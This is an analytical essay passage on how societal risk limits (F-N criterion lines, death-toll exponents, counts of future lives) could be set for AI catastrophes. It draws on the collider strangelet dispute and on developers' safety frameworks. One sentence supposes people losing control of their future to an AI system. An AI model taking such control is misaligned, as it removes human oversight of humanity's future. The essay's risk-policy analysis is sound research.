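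An exponent is easiest to defend when it summarises direct estimates for one type of hazard. A regulator might study past explosions at chemical plants near similar towns, find that the harm other than the n deaths roughly follows n^1.2 − n, and use that formula to save work at the next hundred plants. The regulator should not apply the formula to dams or aircraft without new estimates, or to any plant where the victims would include most of a village.

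## What the dispute implies for limits on AI catastrophes

Developers of the most capable AI systems mostly set limits on what their systems can do rather than on how often a catastrophe may happen. They usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they plan to add safeguards or stop work. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement, for example, is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A developer can set such a threshold without choosing an acceptable frequency for any accident or a slope for an F-N criterion line.

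Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability thresholds mainly show whether harm is possible, and often leave out circumstances that affect how likely it is, such as who might misuse the system. Safety limits in aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, combine the severity of harm with its likelihood.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) reviewed the published safety policies of twelve developers. No developer stated the risk it would accept as a product of severity and probability, though a few put numbers on severity. xAI's policy on misuse referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or badly injured thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

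A death toll without a frequency gives only one of the two coordinates of a point on an F-N chart. On a line with L = 0.01, an accident with 100 deaths is tolerable up to once in 10,000 years at slope −1 and once in a million years at slope −2. xAI's figure is compatible with either slope. A single death-toll threshold also puts an attack that kills 101 people in the same category as one that kills everybody.

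### Proposals for AI risk limits

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers eventually express their risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. If a developer applies the same limit to each possible accident separately, the allowed frequency is inversely proportional to the death toll, as on a line of slope −1. If the developer instead limits the sum of the products across all accidents, it caps expected harm, which is stricter when there are many possible accidents.

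In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung had earlier proposed that developers use risk limits to help set their capability thresholds. A developer would decide how much risk is acceptable, model how an AI system could cause harm, and then work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit. They included an F-N diagram as one way to display a limit, but did not recommend a slope for AI.

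They did describe the Dutch nuclear limit, which allows accidents with 10 × N deaths at a frequency of 0.00001/N² a year. This is the same line as the Dutch criterion for industrial sites, which is 0.001/n² for n deaths. They also cited a survey in which the frequency that regulators accept for 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. An AI regulator copying another industry would therefore have to choose among limits that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

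Koessler and colleagues thought that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable for decisions to be based on a limit alone. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their systems can do, and governments, which know more about possible attackers. A strict limit would also tempt developers to produce low estimates.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) applies an F-N line directly to AI. The limit is F × N^α ≤ k, where α is at least 1, but Yao does not fix α or k. Yao justifies the falling line by arguing that society is less tolerant of larger potential catastrophes. Yao also argues that the possible harm grows without limit as AI becomes more capable, so the acceptable probability of a catastrophe and the acceptable rate of unsafe behaviour must both shrink to zero.

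This argument gives no reason to prefer one slope to another, because every falling line would approach zero if the death toll could grow without limit. But the death toll cannot exceed the whole population, and at that number each of these lines still allows a very small frequency above zero.

### Extending a line to 8 billion deaths

The line of slope −1 through HSE's 50-death point has L = 0.01. HSE proposed that point for industrial sites, so using it for AI is only an illustration. The table extends lines with this L to an accident that kills all 8 billion people on Earth:

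| Slope | Allowed yearly frequency | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 800 billion years |
| −1.2 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 77 trillion years |
| −2 | 1.6 × 10⁻²² | 6.4 billion trillion years |

The anchor point still matters at this scale. The steepest line allows a frequency 50 times as high if it passes through HSE's point at 50 deaths instead of meeting the other lines at one death. But the slope matters far more, since the lines of slope −1 and −2 differ by a factor of 8 billion when they meet at one death.

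No one could show from a safety record that an AI system meets any of these limits. If a type of accident has not happened in T years of operation, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its frequency is below about 3/T. Ten developers operating for ten years without a catastrophe would therefore show only that the frequency is below 3% a year for each. Confirming the limit at slope −1 would take about 2.4 trillion years of operation without a catastrophe.

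A developer would have to rely on an argument that the catastrophe is impossible or almost impossible. Suppose the argument is very good, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and that if there is a mistake, the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in a million a year. The overall probability is then at least 1 in a billion a year, 800 times the limit at slope −1. The developer would fail to meet the limit at every slope in the table, even if the argument is correct.

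The choice between a slope of −1 and −2 changes the verdict only for an AI system whose risk lies between the two limits, and nobody could tell whether a system was in that range. For rare disasters, Bowen proposed keeping the limit the same but demanding more confidence that a plant meets it. This deals with the problem better than a steeper line does. A regulator could require independent checks of the argument that an AI system meets the limit, and ask what would happen if each of the argument's assumptions were wrong.

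A limit on societal risk can still rule out risks that a limit on individual risk would allow. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators limit one person's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. An AI system with a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone would meet that limit exactly, but it would cause 8,000 expected deaths a year and exceed the risk-neutral line by a factor of 800,000.

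### The collider dispute

Physicists had a similar argument about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator due to open in 2000. Some people feared it might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would turn the Earth's matter into more of themselves. Two groups of physicists gave theoretical reasons why this would not happen. They also used natural collisions to calculate upper bounds on the risk, based on the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years and the rate at which astronomers see stars explode.

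One group put the probability of a sudden catastrophe below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this bound by the world's 6 billion people and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, gave 60,000. Kent thought politicians would never have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk as high as the bound should therefore not be acceptable either.

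A risk-neutral official can accept this argument in full, because it needs only the premise that one accident with N deaths is at least as bad as N single deaths, and an exponent of 1 satisfies that. Kent also appealed to risk aversion, on the grounds that people buy insurance and investors want a higher return for taking more risk. Those choices concern money, which people value more when they have less of it, so they do not show that a person's death is worse because others die too.

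Kent then compared the bounds with British policy on nuclear waste, under which a risk of killing about five people was unacceptable if it exceeded 1 in a million a year. Scaling this limit in proportion to the world's population gives about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The scaled limit lies on a line of slope −1, which is stricter than the one in the table only because its L is 2,000 times smaller. Kent considered this limit lenient because it makes no allowance for risk aversion or future generations.

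He also reported several replies to his criticism:

- The group with the Moon-based bounds withdrew its reassuring comments about them and declined to decide what risk was acceptable. It still considered the theoretical reasons sufficient. Kent did not examine those reasons, so his criticism applies only to the claim that the bounds were enough.
- Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The product is indeed not an estimate of deaths, since the true risk may be zero, as Kent stressed. But an official who relies on the bound alone has no evidence that the expected deaths are any lower.
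- Some people said that Kent ignored the benefits of research, which might include a discovery that saves many lives. He accepted that benefits could justify a risk, but not that they could make it negligible.
- Others proposed an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent answered that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one.
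- Another objection was that such strict limits would stop many human activities. Kent thought this premature, because further research before the experiments could have reduced the bounds substantially.

The reply about benefits is stronger for AI than for a collider, because AI might speed up medical research generally, while a collider offers only a vague chance of a useful discovery. Koessler and colleagues accept that larger benefits can justify a less strict limit. They warn that estimating benefits from company revenue, as maritime regulators have done, would leave out much of the value of scientific advances. An official who counts the future lives lost to extinction should also count the future lives that AI might save.

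### A higher exponent or a larger count

Kent's last step was to count the people who would never live if humanity died out. He assumed that the Earth could support 10 billion people, each living 100 years, for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, about 10 million times as many as he had counted before, and lowers his limit to 10⁻²² a year.

This figure is close to the limit of 1.6 × 10⁻²² from the line of slope −2, but the match is accidental, since Kent started from a much smaller L. His reasoning is also different, because he still lowers the allowed frequency in proportion to the loss and has only changed his estimate of how much humanity would lose.

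The difference shows most clearly in accidents that do not end humanity. With L = 0.01, counting 10¹⁷ lives gives a limit of 10⁻¹⁹ for extinction, and an exponent of about 1.72 on the 8 billion immediate deaths gives the same limit. The two methods disagree about smaller accidents:

| Accident | Limit, exponent 1.72 | Limit, counting future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
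| 4 billion deaths, then recovery | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 8 billion deaths | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The middle figure in the last column assumes that the survivors eventually restore the population and that later generations lose nothing. The exponent makes killing half of humanity about a third as bad as killing everyone, whereas counting future lives makes it about 25 million times less bad. The exponent also tightens the limit on an accident with 100 deaths by a factor of 27, although such an accident threatens only the descendants of the people who die.

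*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar distinction between catastrophic risks, which affect about a tenth or more of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and existential risks, which either eliminate humanity or permanently prevent civilisation from achieving what it otherwise might have. An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. If people lost control of their future to an AI system that kept them alive, n would be zero, and so would n^b for every exponent, so an official who fears such an outcome has to count the loss of control itself.

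An exponent of 2 has a stranger result at this scale. With the collider group's bound of 2 in 100 million and a population of 6 billion, the expected disutility is 720 billion, while killing all 6 billion people in separate accidents would count as only 6 billion. That small chance of everyone dying together would thus be 120 times worse than the certainty of everyone dying separately, though humanity ends either way. The exponent gives less weight to deaths that occur separately, but this difference doesn't matter to someone who wants humanity to survive.

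Kent's count of future lives is open to dispute, and he did not claim otherwise. He asked whether the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of almost everyone, if the planet remained habitable. People who think it would not be will leave future lives out of the count, and even those who think it would be might include fewer than he did. If humanity would otherwise last only 10,000 more years, the same calculation gives 10¹² lives, 100,000 times fewer than his figure.

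### Recovery, learning and uncertain estimates

The impossibility of recovering from extinction does not give supporters of extra weight an argument separate from the loss of future generations. Extinction leaves nobody to suffer the indirect harm that follows smaller disasters, so the impossibility of recovery matters only because humanity's future would be lost. Kent's count already includes that loss, and adding an exponent for the same reason would count it twice.

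Stelling and colleagues note that other industries became safer by learning from accidents, and that an irreversible or global catastrophe would remove this feedback. Airlines could investigate a crash and change the design of the next aircraft. After an extinction, nobody would be left to use the lessons, so losing them adds no further harm. But a regulator cannot start with a loose limit and tighten it after such a disaster, which is a strong reason to set limits early, study small incidents and leave a margin for error. Koessler and colleagues likewise suggest a larger safety margin for more consequential and irreversible harm. Such a margin can be a smaller L or a demand for better evidence, and does not require a steeper slope.

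A risk-neutral official already gives most attention to extinction unless its probability is very low. Suppose AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and power grids would kill 1,000 people once every ten years, which is 100 expected deaths a year. The table shows how likely extinction has to be before it counts for more than these attacks:

| Exponent | Yearly probability at which extinction counts for as much |
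|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 80 million |
| 1.2 | 1 in 1.9 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 640 trillion |

Suppose experts disagree about whether AI has a 1 in a million or a 1 in a billion chance of causing extinction each year. The risk-neutral official would put extinction first under the higher estimate, which implies 8,000 expected deaths a year, and the attacks first under the lower one, which implies 8. Better evidence about the probability could therefore change the decision. An official using an exponent of 2 would put extinction first under both estimates, and would still do so if the true probability were 100,000 times smaller than the lower one. That official's ranking would depend almost entirely on the least certain number in the analysis, yet most of what anyone could learn about that number would not change the ranking.

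Counting 10¹⁷ future lives has nearly the same effect as an exponent of 2, since preventing extinction would take priority at any probability above 1 in 1,000 trillion. An official who counts future lives therefore cannot avoid the problem by rejecting the exponent. Unlike the exponent, though, the count depends on assumptions that people can examine and revise, such as how long humanity would otherwise last and whether the attacks might also affect later generations.

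### One limit for each developer or one for the industry

Even with an agreed slope and L, a regulator has to decide whether the limit applies to each model, each developer or the whole industry. The regrouping problem that Evans and Verlander found for industrial sites then returns. Suppose ten developers each have one type of accident that puts them exactly on the line 0.01/n. In one version, every developer's accident would kill all 8 billion people. In another, the accidents would kill 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 1 billion people. The table gives the score v, which must be at most 1 to pass:

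| Judgement | All ten accidents kill 8 billion | Ten different death tolls |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer separately | 1 | 1 |
| Industry, same line | 10 | 1.11 |
| Industry, line ten times higher | 1 | 0.11 |
| Industry's expected deaths per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each developer passes alone, but the industry fails when judged against the same line. If the regulator raises the line tenfold to allow for ten developers, the industry passes in both versions. In the version with different death tolls, every developer could exceed its own limit ninefold and the industry would still pass. A ceiling on expected deaths would treat both versions alike, because their expected deaths are the same. The line also permits far more expected deaths than these accidents cause. If each developer's curve filled the line up to 8 billion deaths, the ten would together have about 2.3 expected deaths a year.

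Raising the limit as the number of operators grows makes less sense for AI developers than for chemical plants. Ten plants in ten towns put different people at risk, whereas ten AI developers whose systems could kill everyone all put the same 8 billion people at risk. An eleventh developer gives no one a reason to accept more danger unless it brings enough extra benefit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* accordingly defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, although it recommends that developers set and document their own tolerance while no regulator does so.

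A regulator could keep the industry's total limit fixed and divide it among developers. If the limit were 0.01 expected deaths a year, each of ten equal developers would get 0.001. If a developer's only possible accident were human extinction, the frequency of that accident could be no more than 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ a year. Each developer could divide its share among its models, so releasing five specialised models instead of one general model would not increase its allowance. According to Koessler and colleagues, American regulators of rocket launches replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The limit for the whole risk was therefore close to the sum of the limits for its parts.

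Dividing a total is harder when developers measure only the risk they add, called marginal risk. This is the difference in risk between the world with a model and the world without it. Suppose ten developers release nearly identical models, any of which would let an attacker cause a catastrophe, and the attacker has a 1 in a million chance of doing so each year. Removing one model would change almost nothing, because the attacker could use another, so each developer can correctly report a marginal risk close to zero. All ten would pass a limit of any slope, even though together they have created a 1 in a million annual risk.

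Developers' policies have contained reasoning of this kind. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, Anthropic said that if another developer built a dangerous system without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and it might lower its own required safeguards. OpenAI's policy also allowed for comparison with competitors. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues more broadly that promoters of AI have replaced limits on risk with arms-race logic, accepting lower safety in return for faster adoption.

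Marginal risk is a reasonable way to judge whether stopping one developer would make people safer. It may not if nine others offer the same system. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that when each developer measures itself against a moving baseline, the total risk can rise without anyone noticing. They also find that developers' policies often do not explain how to add up different risks, or leave the method implicit. Koessler and colleagues add that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

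To avoid this, a regulator would have to estimate the risk from all ten models together, compare it with the risk before any of them existed, and only then decide how much each developer must reduce its share. In the example, the estimate would be 1 in a million a year, or 8,000 expected deaths a year if the catastrophe killed everyone. The total would be the same whichever model the attacker was likely to use.
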